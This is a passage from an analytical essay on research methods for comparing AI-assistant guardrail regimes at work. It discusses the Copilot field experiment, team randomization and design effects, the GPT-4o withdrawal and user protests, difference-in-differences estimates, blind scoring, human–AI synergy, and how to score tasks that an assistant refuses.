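The Copilot experiment by Dillon and colleagues is much larger, with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, but it measures less. It ran between September 2023 and October 2024, when Microsoft 365 Copilot was new, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. Copilot added AI to the email, meeting and document programs that workers already used. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences and agreed to distribute at least 50 of them by lottery. Dillon and colleagues followed the lottery's winners and losers for up to 24 weeks.

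Microsoft's programs recorded when people opened emails, joined meetings and edited documents, and researchers had to convert these records into hours. They counted an email session from when someone opened a message until 15 minutes passed without the person opening another, or until the person closed the last message, if that came sooner. They treated a document as complete once it had received 90% of its edits.

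| Measure | Before the trial | Effect of a licence | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email per week | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Blocks of 30 minutes or more away from email, per week | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours | +4.0 hours |
| Time in meetings per week | 5.2 hours | +0.1 hours, not distinguishable from zero | +0.2 hours, not distinguishable from zero |
| Documents completed per week | 0.76 | +0.03, not distinguishable from zero | +0.07, not distinguishable from zero |
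| Time to complete a document with several authors | 288 hours | −42 hours | −73 hours |

The third column compares everyone who won a licence with everyone who did not, whether or not they used it. The last column estimates the effect on people who became regular users because of the licence, meaning they used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The researchers in effect calculate this by dividing the third column's estimate by the difference in regular use between the groups, which attributes the whole gain to regular users. If occasional users also saved time, the last column is too high.

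Workers handled email faster with Copilot, a change they could make alone. Their meetings stayed as long as before, even though they used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues suggest that shortening meetings requires coworkers to agree on new habits, and few of those coworkers had the tool. A laboratory study of individuals could not have found this difference between email and meetings.

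The results also depend heavily on how researchers count working time. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, counted only the time people spent reading messages. By that measure, workers spent about 3 hours a week on email and a licence saved them 12 minutes, compared with 1.3 hours in the later paper. Neither figure is wrong, but they would give an employer very different impressions of the tool.

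But time, however it is defined, does not measure the quality of the work. To protect privacy, the researchers never saw what people wrote. They found that workers with Copilot answered about as many email conversations as before, which is mild evidence that they were not neglecting email, but their replies might have been better or worse. A shared document finished three days early could be a success or a rushed job. The ambiguity would be greater in a comparison of guardrail regimes. If Ruth spends two more hours on each report than Karim, we cannot tell from the records whether she is learning to write conclusions or struggling with an unhelpful assistant.

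### Assigning people, teams or firms

Both experiments assigned individuals, so people with and without AI worked at the same firms. The comparison is precise because the firm's clients, managers and busy seasons affect both groups. However, one person's regime can affect a colleague's results, which is called spillover. Ruth can ask Karim to run a question through his more generous assistant, or copy the structure of his reports. Spillover usually makes the two regimes look more alike than they are, but it can also exaggerate the difference, for instance if Karim spends his afternoons helping Ruth and his own work suffers.

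Leakage and spillover were both concerns in the Copilot experiment. Some workers in the control group obtained licences anyway, and people in either group could use other chatbots. To check for spillover, Dillon and colleagues tested whether results differed for workers who had more close coworkers with Copilot. They found no significant differences, but even in the group with more, an average of only 37% of close coworkers had access. The test therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a whole team works under the same rules.

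Assigning whole teams contains most of the spillover if people work mainly within their team. It also lets researchers study co-written work, which has no clear regime when its writers are individually assigned to different ones. Comparing larger units can also capture effects on bystanders. La Gaceta describes a study of 1,559 judges in Pakistan that compared a district with no judges in an AI programme with one where a fifth of the judges received AI and training. The study estimated a gain of about 1,848 resolved cases a year, which would include any effect on the other four-fifths of judges.

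Assigning whole teams rather than individuals requires a larger sample. Teammates share a manager, a type of client and a set of habits, so the tenth member of a team adds less information than someone from another team would. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity as the share of all variation in an outcome that lies between teams. It is 0 if teammates are no more alike than strangers and 1 if all members of the same team score the same.

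Let σ² be the variance of individual scores and *m* the number of people in each team. If teammates were unrelated, the variance of a team's average would be σ²/*m*. But each person's score also moves with those of *m* − 1 teammates, so the variance becomes

σ²/*m* × [1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the sample must grow to keep the same precision. With teams of 10 and an ICC of 0.05, it is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. A trial that would need 400 people with individual assignment needs 580 people, or 58 teams, with team assignment.

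Each additional person recruited from the same team adds less information. However large a team is, it provides no more information than 1/ICC unrelated people, which is 20 people when the ICC is 0.05. A company with eight departments is therefore a poor place for a trial that randomizes by department, even if it employs 10,000 people.

Assigning whole firms contains spillover best but is usually far too expensive. In the Copilot experiment, the firm accounted for 25.6% of the variation in how often licence holders used the tool. Average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. If we treat that share of variation as an ICC of about 0.25, a trial with 50 people per firm has a design effect of about 13. The ICC for the quality of people's work may be much lower, but use is one of the most important outcomes to measure in a guardrail trial.

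For most employers, randomizing by team is probably the best compromise. Researchers can improve precision by pairing similar teams before randomizing and by adjusting for each team's earlier scores.

### Changing regimes in stages

An employer may refuse to keep half its teams under rules that it expects to be worse. A staged rollout, also called a stepped-wedge trial, avoids this problem by moving every team to the new regime at randomly assigned dates. Suppose 30 teams start under Karim's loose regime. A lottery divides them into six groups of five, and one group moves to Ruth's strict regime at the start of each month from the second to the seventh. From the second month to the sixth, researchers can compare teams that have moved with teams that are still waiting.

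The dates have to be random. If managers choose them, they may delay the change for teams with a difficult client, and the waiting teams will then look worse for reasons unrelated to the regime. Firms in the Copilot experiment also started on different dates, but Dillon and colleagues based their estimates only on comparisons between workers at the same firm.

The analysis has to compare teams in the same month. Comparing each team only with its own past would mix the effect of the strict regime with the effects of anything else that changes as the regime becomes more common, such as the economy or the analysts' experience. The analysis should also avoid using teams that adopted the regime early as the comparison for teams that adopt it later. If the regime's benefits build up slowly, the early teams are still improving when the later ones adopt it, and subtracting that improvement makes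 the regime look worse than it is.

The schedule has a more basic weakness for measuring effects over months. In month six of the example, the first group has spent five months under the strict regime and only the last group is still waiting, so any estimate of the five-month effect compares five teams with five others. A month later nobody is waiting, so the six-month effect has no comparison group. The employer could instead move most of the groups in the first two months and leave the others where they are until the study ends. That gives up part of what made the rollout attractive, but it keeps a comparison for the later months.

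A rollout in one direction also estimates only the effect of switching people from a generous assistant to a strict one. People used to the generous assistant may resent hints that a newcomer would accept. To estimate the difference between starting with one and starting with the other, a trial would need some new teams or users to start with each assistant.

### What an employer would have to change

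The patent and Copilot experiments both compare having an AI tool with not having it, so neither compares two sets of guardrails. The 0.38 SD gain in patent drafting is the combined effect of one custom tool and the training that came with it. A version that only commented on lawyers' own drafts might have produced half the gain, or helped the juniors more in the review without AI. The Signal reports the authors' suggestion that people may need a foundation of expertise before AI assistance can build lasting skill. A trial could test that by giving some juniors hints and others finished drafts, but in the patent experiment every lawyer with access had the same tool.

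To run such a trial, an employer would have to give everyone the same assistant and let the lottery decide only which rules it follows. An administrator could set these rules for each team, for example through a system prompt that the analysts can't edit. Both groups should get equally long training. Recruitment might be easier than for a trial with a no-AI group, since METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has struggled to find software developers willing to work without AI.

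The sample would probably have to be larger, because the difference in effect between two versions of one assistant is likely to be smaller than that between an assistant and no assistant. The number of people needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a difference of 0.19 SD, half the gain in the patent experiment, takes four times as many people as detecting one of 0.38 SD, before allowing for the design effect.

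For a guardrail trial, the employer would also have to share the finished reports, which Microsoft's researchers never saw, and the conversation logs, and allow a few tests without the assistant during paid hours. Analysts will reasonably worry about who sees their individual scores and logs. Unless the employer promises to keep these from managers, and analysts believe the promise, they may take their awkward questions to a chatbot on their phone instead of the assistant.

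Finally, the employer must keep the rules unchanged for six months, which is hard to do. Two firms that agreed to join the Copilot experiment never carried out the lottery, and five others left before week 24. Under a strict regime, the pressure to stop would be greatest in the early weeks, before any gain in skill appears. The employer and the researchers could agree in advance how large a fall in quality would end the trial, so that a complaint from one client doesn't end it.

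Many employers will see little reason to spend staff time on tests without the assistant when their clients pay only for the finished report. Firms like the patent firms have the strongest reason to run these tests, because they need today's juniors to be able to check the assistant's work in seven years.

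## The case for observing partnerships that already exist

Researchers can start new partnerships and follow them for six months, but they can't assign anyone a partnership that is already three years old. Many people have built such partnerships for their own reasons, without a study paying or reminding them. If guardrails matter most once a person has routines, shared notes and trust to lose, a trial that starts with new partnerships may understate the guardrails' effects.

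Existing partnerships also go through changes that researchers could not arrange. An ethics committee would probably reject a plan to take away, without warning, an assistant that people rely on for income or emotional support, but companies do this when they update their products. Because users don't choose these changes, studying them partly avoids the bias that arises when people pick their own assistant.

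Researchers who observe existing partnerships can also study the surprise of a new rule. Participants in a trial know that somebody will set rules for them, but Karim might discover halfway through a report that his assistant no longer writes conclusions.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The best-documented change of this kind involves GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and kept as the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes what happened next, and each step gives researchers some evidence and a different problem.

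| Date | What OpenAI did | Problem for a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o | A new model, new behaviour and a loss of choice arrived together |
| Later in August 2025 | Restored GPT-4o as an option after protests | The people who went back to it chose to do so |
| September 2025 | Announced, and later confirmed, that it could switch sensitive conversations to another model, whichever one the user had selected | The guardrail worked by changing the model, and its exact start is unclear |
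| 13 February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Users had about two weeks' notice, so they may have changed their habits before the date |

Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and coded what it was about. About 13% described practical dependence on the model, 27% described an emotional bond, and 6% described both.

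The accounts of lost workflows are the most relevant to joint work. People wrote that they had learned GPT-4o's quirks, developed ways of prompting it and built routines around what it produced. One person, who ran a creative business, called the model a partner and its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". A benchmark comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 would not measure this kind of loss, because even if GPT-5 is better at a task, someone with fifteen months' practice on GPT-4o may do the task worse for a while after the switch.

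Lai also found that people objected to how the change was made. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights more often than other posts (27.7% compared with 14.9%). Among the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", the figure was 51.6%, though Lai treats this result as only suggestive because the group is so small. If the pattern holds, a rule could harm a partnership partly because the company imposed it, and a trial with willing participants would tend to understate that harm.

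Wu's larger study covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 authors from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, and 11% cited personal support or a history of working together. Of that second group, 63% also cited trust or the relationship, so these users did not clearly separate a working partnership from a personal one. About a fifth of the posts that made a specific demand objected to interventions in the model's behavior, including routing and safety mechanisms.

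These percentages are approximate because a language model, GPT-4o mini, coded the posts. One person recoded 200 posts to check the reasons. For the category on working history, that person and a panel of five models agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Did the model become less empathetic?

Many of the protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, each with ten fixed user messages, and ran every conversation five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated scorer rated the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on several qualities.

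Average empathy scores were between 8.73 and 8.83 for all three models, and the differences were not statistically significant. But GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 compared with 8.41) and slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 compared with 9.70). In a conversation with a 17-year-old who disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

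Keeman and Keeman suggest that users noticed a change in how the models handled risk and mistook it for a loss of empathy. They also suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so people remembered its best moments. The study included no users, so neither explanation has direct support.

The finding on empathy is weaker than the paper's title implies. The protesters were mostly complaining about GPT-5, but the study tested a smaller related model. The scores cluster near 9 out of 10, which may leave the scorer little room to detect a difference that people can feel. The first author's company makes the scorer, and nobody had yet checked it against human experts. The GPT-4o in the test may also not have been the version that people missed, because Keeman and Keeman used OpenAI's programming interface. According to Wu, OpenAI never released a dated copy of the later ChatGPT version there.

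The study does show why user reports need a second source of evidence. If Ruth says her assistant has become "less creative" since an update, she has probably noticed a real change. The change could be in the model's ideas, but it could equally be shorter answers, more warnings or a cooler tone. To find out, researchers would need to run her old prompts on both versions and have people compare the replies without knowing which version produced them.

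### Estimating the effect of a change

In February 2023 the companion app Replika stopped allowing erotic role-play. This looks closer to a pure change of guardrails, though outsiders cannot easily confirm that the underlying model stayed the same. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man whose chatbot "wife" of three years suddenly began to rebuff him. De Freitas and colleagues studied both the Replika change and the launch of GPT-5 as natural experiments, meaning events outside researchers' control that divide people or periods somewhat as an experiment would. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) cites their work as direct evidence that people can experience a major update as the loss of a relationship.

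The simplest way to analyse such an event is an interrupted time series. Researchers measure an outcome many times before and after the change, extend the earlier trend forward, and see how far the later results depart from it:

outcome in week *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × (1 after the change, 0 before) + *d* × (weeks since the change) + random variation

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the weekly trend before the change, *c* is the sudden jump at the change, and *d* is the difference in the weekly trend afterwards. Suppose analysts' report scores were rising by 0.5 points a week, dropped 6 points when a strict regime began, and then rose by 1 point a week. Then *c* is −6 and *d* is +0.5. After 12 weeks the estimated effect is −6 + 0.5 × 12 = 0, so the scores are back where the old trend would have put them. Comparing one week before the change with one week after would have shown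 only the drop.

With this method, the effects of anything else that happened in the same week get mixed into the result. Pooling many changes helps, because the same coincidence is unlikely to accompany all of them. *Identity Continuity* describes a 2026 study of 30 disruptions to AI companions on several platforms. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings on Reddit increased immediately after the disruptions. But a disruption may also change who posts, so an increase in distressed posts does not necessarily mean an equal increase in distressed people.

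A comparison group deals with coincidences more directly. Suppose a provider tightens its rules for customers on one subscription plan and leaves another plan alone. The average score for joint work falls from 72 to 60 among affected users. Among unaffected users it falls from 70 to 67, perhaps because the month's tasks were harder. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the second change from the first:

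(60 − 72) − (67 − 70) = −12 − (−3) = −9

The new rules, on this estimate, cost affected users 9 points. A simple before-and-after comparison would have blamed the rules for all 12.

The estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption that the affected users' average would also have fallen by 3 points if the rules had stayed the same. The two groups don't need to start at the same level. Nobody can check the assumption directly, but earlier data can make it more or less believable. Suppose the scores are a month apart, and in the month before the change the affected users' average fell from 76 to 72 while the unaffected users' average fell from 71 to 70. The affected group was then already losing 3 points a month relative to the other. If that would have continued anyway, the rule change accounts for only 6 of the 9 points.

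The change itself can also violate the assumption. Unaffected users may read the complaints and start to distrust their own assistant, which would make the estimate too small. If the provider announces the change in advance, affected users may rewrite their prompts or try competitors before it happens, so the "before" score no longer describes the old partnership.

A bundled change causes a different problem, which perfect parallel trends would not solve. If the provider introduced a new model on the same day as the new rules, the 9 points would be the combined effect of both. The rules might have lowered the outcome by 9 points while the model had no effect, or the rules might have lowered it by 12 while a better model raised it by 3. The data fit both explanations equally well. To choose between them, researchers would need a third group that received only the rules or only the model.

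OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 in August 2025 changed the model, its manner and the user's freedom to choose at the same time, so even an excellent study of people's work before and after could not show what the guardrails contributed. The September routing affected only some conversations, so researchers with access to logs could compare the same people's sensitive and ordinary conversations before and after it. They would still be estimating the combined effect of the rule and the model it brought in.

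### Close studies of a few cases

All these methods need an outcome to compare. Close studies of a few partnerships can show which outcomes a researcher would otherwise have overlooked.

*Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* describes how Mehmed Zahid Çögenli wrote two articles from the same record of an app project, 843 turns of conversation between the project's founder and an AI assistant. Both articles began with the question of how people keep a long collaboration going when the assistant forgets. Çögenli developed one article with Claude and the other with ChatGPT, and kept the two conversations separate.

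The article written with Claude is about the work people do to keep a collaboration usable, while the one written with ChatGPT is about the changing state of the project itself, parts of which no AI system ever sees. Two judges might have given the articles identical marks for quality without noticing that the partnerships had led one scholar to different subjects.

To trace how this happened, the study lists the moments that changed the direction of the work, 16 with Claude and 18 with ChatGPT. Each entry records what prompted the change, what the person and the system did, and what trace it left in the finished article. At one point Claude had divided the app project into episodes, and Çögenli objected that the divisions cut through the process. Claude checked, found that 68 of 128 decisions fell outside the episodes, and stopped using the episodes as the main unit of analysis. The failed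 idea doesn't appear as a result, but it determined the next direction of the inquiry.

A guardrail study could keep the same kind of record. When Ruth's assistant declines to draft a conclusion, she may retest her argument and find a flaw, or she may write up a weak argument because she is tired. The record would show which happened and whether it affected the report. It would also prevent a common misreading of logs, which is to assume that users who continue a conversation have accepted what the system proposed. Çögenli found that they had not necessarily done so.

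The study can't show that the difference between the articles came from using Claude or ChatGPT. Each system produced only one article, and two attempts with the same system might have differed just as much. Çögenli also finished the Claude article first, applied that experience to the second, and then analysed both.

In a study at the University of California, Berkeley, Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan followed a US technology company with about 200 employees for eight months, from April to December 2025 according to Willison (2026). Ye was regularly on site, sat in on meetings and watched people work. The researchers also conducted more than 40 interviews, which Fortune (2026) reports covered engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company offered AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

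Ye told Counts, who interviewed her for the university's Haas School of Business, that work became more intense in three ways. People took on tasks that used to belong to someone else, sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and kept several AI processes running while they did other things. They spoke of momentum while prompting and experimenting, but when they looked back over their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off.

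A trial that asked people to rate each session might therefore record steady satisfaction while the partnership was becoming harder to sustain, so it would also need to ask about the past month. A trial that scored only an individual's output would miss extra work for other people. Landymore reports in *Researchers Studied What Happens When Workplaces Seriously Embrace AI* that engineers at the firm spent more time correcting AI-generated code that colleagues had passed to them. Similarly, if Karim's generous assistant lets him write twice as many reports, somebody else may have to check the extra ones.

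The findings are preliminary and come from one company, with no comparison group. Deadlines, growth or ambitious managers may have caused some of the extra work. The study also didn't compare guardrails, so it doesn't show whether a stricter assistant would have slowed the expansion or just added frustration.

### Silent users and bundled causes

Critics of observation can point out that people who protest are unusual. The 381 accounts in Lai's sample and the 6,270 in Wu's belong to people who cared enough to post under a campaign's hashtag, and Lai and Wu both warn against treating these people as typical.

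Such a sample can greatly overstate how common serious harm is. Suppose an update affects a million people and seriously harms the work of 5% of them. If 1% of the harmed users and 0.01% of the others post about it, there will be 500 harmed posters and 95 others. A researcher who reads the posts would find that 84% of the posters were seriously harmed, compared with 5% of all affected users.

The sample can also miss harm. Someone who moves to another assistant may never post, and Wu found that only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives. Ruth, who has quietly stopped asking hard questions, would not appear in the sample either. A provider's logs would include her, which is one reason large-scale log studies are better for studying habits and how much people still decide for themselves.

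Bundled causes are a harder problem, because more data of the same kind doesn't help. If users all receive a new model and new rules on the same day, researchers can't isolate the effect of the rules by observing a million users instead of a thousand.

Defenders of observation can accept both criticisms and still argue that trials need observational work. A trial can find effects only on the outcomes it measures, and researchers tend to choose outcomes they already know about. The GPT-4o protests suggest recording how long people take to rebuild their routines after a change, and whether they had any say in it. The Berkeley study suggests measuring the range of tasks people take on and the burden on their colleagues. Çögenli's articles suggest asking what the work is about as well as how good it is. Observation can identify these outcomes without a typical sample, because a single clear case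 is enough to show that something can happen and is worth measuring.

This reply is convincing, but it limits observation to supporting evidence on questions of cause. To do more, researchers would have to start observing before the next change. Two weeks' notice is enough time to write a questionnaire but not to record months of joint work. A research group could recruit several hundred people who already work with different assistants, collect their logs with permission, and score one ordinary piece of work from each person every month. When a company next changed its rules, the group would already have trends for both affected and unaffected users, including those who never complain. It could still separate the effects of the new rules from those of a new model only if the company introduced them on different days.

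## How to measure the quality of joint work

Trials, workplace experiments and observational studies all need a way to score the work. A supporter of either Ruth's strict regime or Karim's generous one could find a respectable outcome measure that favors it, so researchers have to justify their choice of measure on grounds other than the results.

### Blind scoring and its limits

When judges score blind to the trial arm, their opinions of strict or generous assistants can't easily influence a report's score. In the retail experiment from *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, a language model (GPT-4o mini) graded every document. Eight trained people also graded a sample of 96 documents, without knowing the condition or the model's scores.

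Two people rated each document in the sample, and they often disagreed. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which can also measure similarity between teammates, was 0.47 for these raters. This means that real differences between the documents accounted for roughly 47% of the variation in scores, and the raters accounted for the rest.

Random disagreement doesn't favour either arm, but it widens the spread of scores, so a real effect looks smaller in standard deviations:

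observed effect = true effect × √ICC

If one such rater scored each report, a regime that improves reports by 0.3 SD would appear to improve them by only 0.3 × √0.47 ≈ 0.21 SD. The trial would need about twice as many people to detect it. Averaging the scores of several raters helps, provided that they don't share the same bias. With *k* raters, the ICC of the average is

*k* × ICC / [1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC]

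which gives 0.64 for two raters and 0.78 for four. The retail researchers suspected that their scoring criteria were ambiguous, so clearer criteria might have helped more cheaply than extra raters.

An AI grader is cheap enough to score everything, but it makes its own errors. In the retail experiment, it scored documents 4.9 points higher than people did, on scales with a maximum of 20 or 22. This inflation was about the same in both arms, so it didn't bias the comparison. The grader also favored long documents, which could have biased it. On the paired task, the correlation between length and score was 0.65, and control pairs wrote 740 words on average, compared with 454 for pairs who followed the protocol. Adjusting for length reduced the gap between the arms from 4.96 points to 3.34.

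Whether to adjust scores for length depends on why long documents score well. The adjustment removes an error if the grader rewards padding, but it removes part of the real effect if longer documents contain more useful analysis. An assistant that drafts whole sections will probably produce longer reports than one that gives hints, so a guardrail trial would face this problem in every comparison. A word limit on the assigned reports avoids most of it.

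Judges may also guess the arm from the prose. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports a student experiment in which access to AI increased by 22 percentage points the share of essay text that a detector flagged as AI-generated. Karim's reports might also read more like a chatbot's than Ruth's do. Researchers can ask the judges to guess which regime produced each report. If the judges guess much better than chance, the scoring was not really blind.

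Even accurate, blind judges can't show a difference if the task is too easy. In the retail experiment, 68.1% of the documents from the individual task received the maximum score of 20. This ceiling effect hides any differences in quality among those documents. The average score was 18.1 for people trained to treat the AI as a thought partner and 17.3 for people who had standard training, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They then compared the share of perfect scores, which was 77.0% in the first group and 61.8% in the second. But they chose that comparison after seeing the scores, and many people in both groups never submitted a document, so the result is only a hypothesis for a later study to test.

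Over six months, as people and their routines improve, more reports reach the maximum score, and the measured gap between the arms shrinks even if the better regime keeps its advantage. Researchers might mistake this for evidence that the guardrails stop mattering. To avoid this mistake, they can test the tasks beforehand on experienced users who have the more generous assistant. Judges could also compare two reports at a time and choose the better one, since that method has no maximum score.

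### Better than the person, or better than both

A joint report's score means little unless we know what the person and the AI would each have scored alone. For example, if the person would have scored 60 and the AI 75, a joint score of 72 is 12 points better than the person alone but 3 points worse than the AI alone. Researchers often use the word synergy only for a gain over the better of the two, and by that standard the synergy here is −3.

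Synergy seems to be uncommon. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses a meta-analysis in which human–AI combinations did not, on average, outperform the better of the human or the AI alone. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* notes that content creation was an exception.

Part of the difficulty may be mathematical. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a result that synergy is generally impossible if the rule for combining the person's and the AI's answers uses only each one's overall accuracy. If the AI is right 75% of the time and the person 60%, someone who knows only those figures does best by always following the AI, which gives 75% accuracy and no synergy. To do better, the person has to recognise which of the AI's answers are wrong.

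People may learn to do this from experience. In the 2025 re-analysis, synergy was somewhat higher in studies where participants learned how their decisions had turned out, though the evidence is tentative. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants also received this feedback and with negative synergy when they did not. Analysts get such feedback over months, for example when a client disputes a forecast, so a single session may understate what a partnership can achieve. Feedback from the researchers could have the same effect, so either both arms or neither should receive it.

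Synergy can mislead when comparing guardrails, because guardrails also change what the AI can do alone. Suppose an analyst scores 60 alone, 72 with a loose assistant and 68 with a strict one. The loose assistant scores 75 alone, but the strict one produces only hints, which would score 40 as a report. Synergy is then 72 − 75 = −3 with the loose assistant and 68 − 60 = +8 with the strict one, although the strict one leads to worse reports. If the researchers use the unrestricted model's score of 75 as the AI-alone baseline for both, synergy is −3 with the loose assistant and −7 with the strict one, which matches the ranking by report quality.

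### Separating solo and collaborative ability

Some people write excellent reports alone but get little from an assistant. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimate these two abilities separately. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions together, so that people who get harder questions don't appear less able. In simplified form, the idea is:

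log-odds of solving a question alone = solo ability − difficulty

log-odds of solving it with the AI = collaborative ability + the AI's contribution − difficulty

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a value of 0 means 50%. Two people with a solo ability of 0 each have a 50% chance of solving a question of difficulty 0 on their own, so a test without AI would rate them as equal. If the AI adds 1 to the log-odds and their collaborative abilities are 0 and 1, their chances with the AI are 73% and 88%.

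To estimate both individual and collaborative ability, researchers need to see people working with and without the AI. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people doing reasoning tasks. Performance rose by 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 23 with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. People who did well alone still did best with AI, but those who did worse alone gained more. People who were better at working out what somebody else knows or believes had higher collaborative ability, but did no better alone.

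A simple comparison of people with and without AI can't show whether they thought with the AI or copied its answers. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) addresses this with the same data by looking at questions the AI could not solve alone, where copying its answer would not help. People still did significantly better on these questions with the AI than without it. Those who gained more on them also tended to gain more on the questions the AI could solve (a correlation of 0.80). The two kinds of gain still appear to reflect distinct abilities, since modelling them separately improved predictions by about five times the standard error.

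This is good evidence against pure copying, but participants seem to have answered the questions alone before answering them with the AI. Some of the gain may come from the second look, which can help with a hard question even without an assistant. Comparison with a group that gets a second attempt without AI would show how much.

In a guardrail trial, researchers could estimate solo and collaborative ability in each arm at the start and after six months. They might find that a strict regime raises solo ability and leaves collaborative ability unchanged. They would have to adapt the model to report scores, because reports are not simply right or wrong. They should also be careful about treating collaborative ability as one skill, since someone who has learned to get useful hints may be no better at checking finished drafts.

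Researchers can make the comparison more precise by measuring participants' personal traits before assigning regimes, then adjusting for chance differences in those traits between the arms. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence* (Ming, 2026) reports preliminary evidence that perspective-taking, intellectual humility and curiosity, rather than raw cognitive ability, distinguished the people who worked best with AI.

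### Scoring tasks that the assistant refuses

Refusals can reverse a comparison of quality. Suppose a trial sets 100 tasks, and people using a loose assistant average 70 across all of them. A strict assistant refuses 10 of the tasks, and people using it average 72 on the other 90. Which assistant scores higher depends on how the researchers count the refused tasks.

| Treatment of the 10 refused tasks | Average under the strict regime | Difference from the loose regime |
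|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 72.0 | +2.0 |
| Count them as zero | 64.8 | −5.2 |
| Score what people write alone, which averages 50 | 69.8 | −0.2 |

Leaving out refused tasks is the most misleading choice, because assistants don't refuse tasks at random. If the 10 refused tasks are also the hardest, people with the loose assistant might average only 40 on them. Their overall average of 70 would then mean they averaged 73.3 on the other 90. On those 90 tasks, which both assistants accept, they are therefore 1.3 points ahead of people with the strict assistant, who had appeared to be 2 points ahead.

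Researchers should give a zero only if nobody delivers anything. At work, people usually finish the task another way, so researchers should score whatever is ready by the deadline, whether a person or an AI wrote it. They should also record how long it took, because a report's score doesn't show that Ruth was still fixing it at midnight. If she used another chatbot, the score still counts toward her assigned regime, because that regime led her to use it.

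Sometimes there is no work to score. In the retail experiment's pair task, 26.8% of the pairs who had to follow the protocol produced no document, compared with 4.1% of the control pairs. The researchers reported this as a result in itself, and calculated Lee bounds to see how much the missing documents could have distorted the difference in quality. This method assumes that the protocol could stop a pair from producing a document but never cause one to produce it. Some control pairs would therefore have produced nothing under the protocol, but nobody knows which, so the researchers removed the best 23.7% of the control documents and then, separately, the worst 23.7%. Each removal left the same share of pairs with documents in both groups. The estimated effect of the protocol ranged from −3.3 to −7.0 points, so it was negative at both bounds. For the individual task, the bounds were −1.6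 and +1.9, so the effect could have been positive or negative.

None of these methods works for requests the assistant should refuse. If someone asks for help with fraud, a polished result shouldn't count in favour of the loose regime. The set tasks should therefore be legitimate work, and a separate test can check whether each regime blocks harmful requests.

### Work with the assistant and work without it

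*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of two guardrail setups on one model. It ran in high-school mathematics lessons in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students, according to Knowledge at Wharton. One group practised with GPT Base, which behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT, and another with GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers. Both tools ran on GPT-4. A control group had only its usual books and notes. The trial covered four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

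*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises a study in which GPT Base raised students' performance on practice problems by 48% and GPT Tutor raised it by 127%, relative to the control group. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group showed no detectable deficit. If the researchers had scored only the assisted work, they would have concluded that both versions helped.

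The trial is encouraging for hint-only limits, but it doesn't isolate their effect because GPT Tutor also contained material from teachers, which could account for some of its advantage during practice. Students' assisted work improved by 127% with GPT Tutor, but the exam showed no measurable gain in what they could do alone compared with studying from their books.

Even a few minutes of unrestricted help can affect unaided work. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three online experiments lasting about 13 to 15 minutes. Some participants worked on problems with access to GPT-5, which had been given the correct solutions, while others worked alone. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and set everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and they didn't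 lose pay for skipping or answering incorrectly.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI (had AI before / never had it) | Skipped (had AI before / never had it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7%, not distinguishable |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

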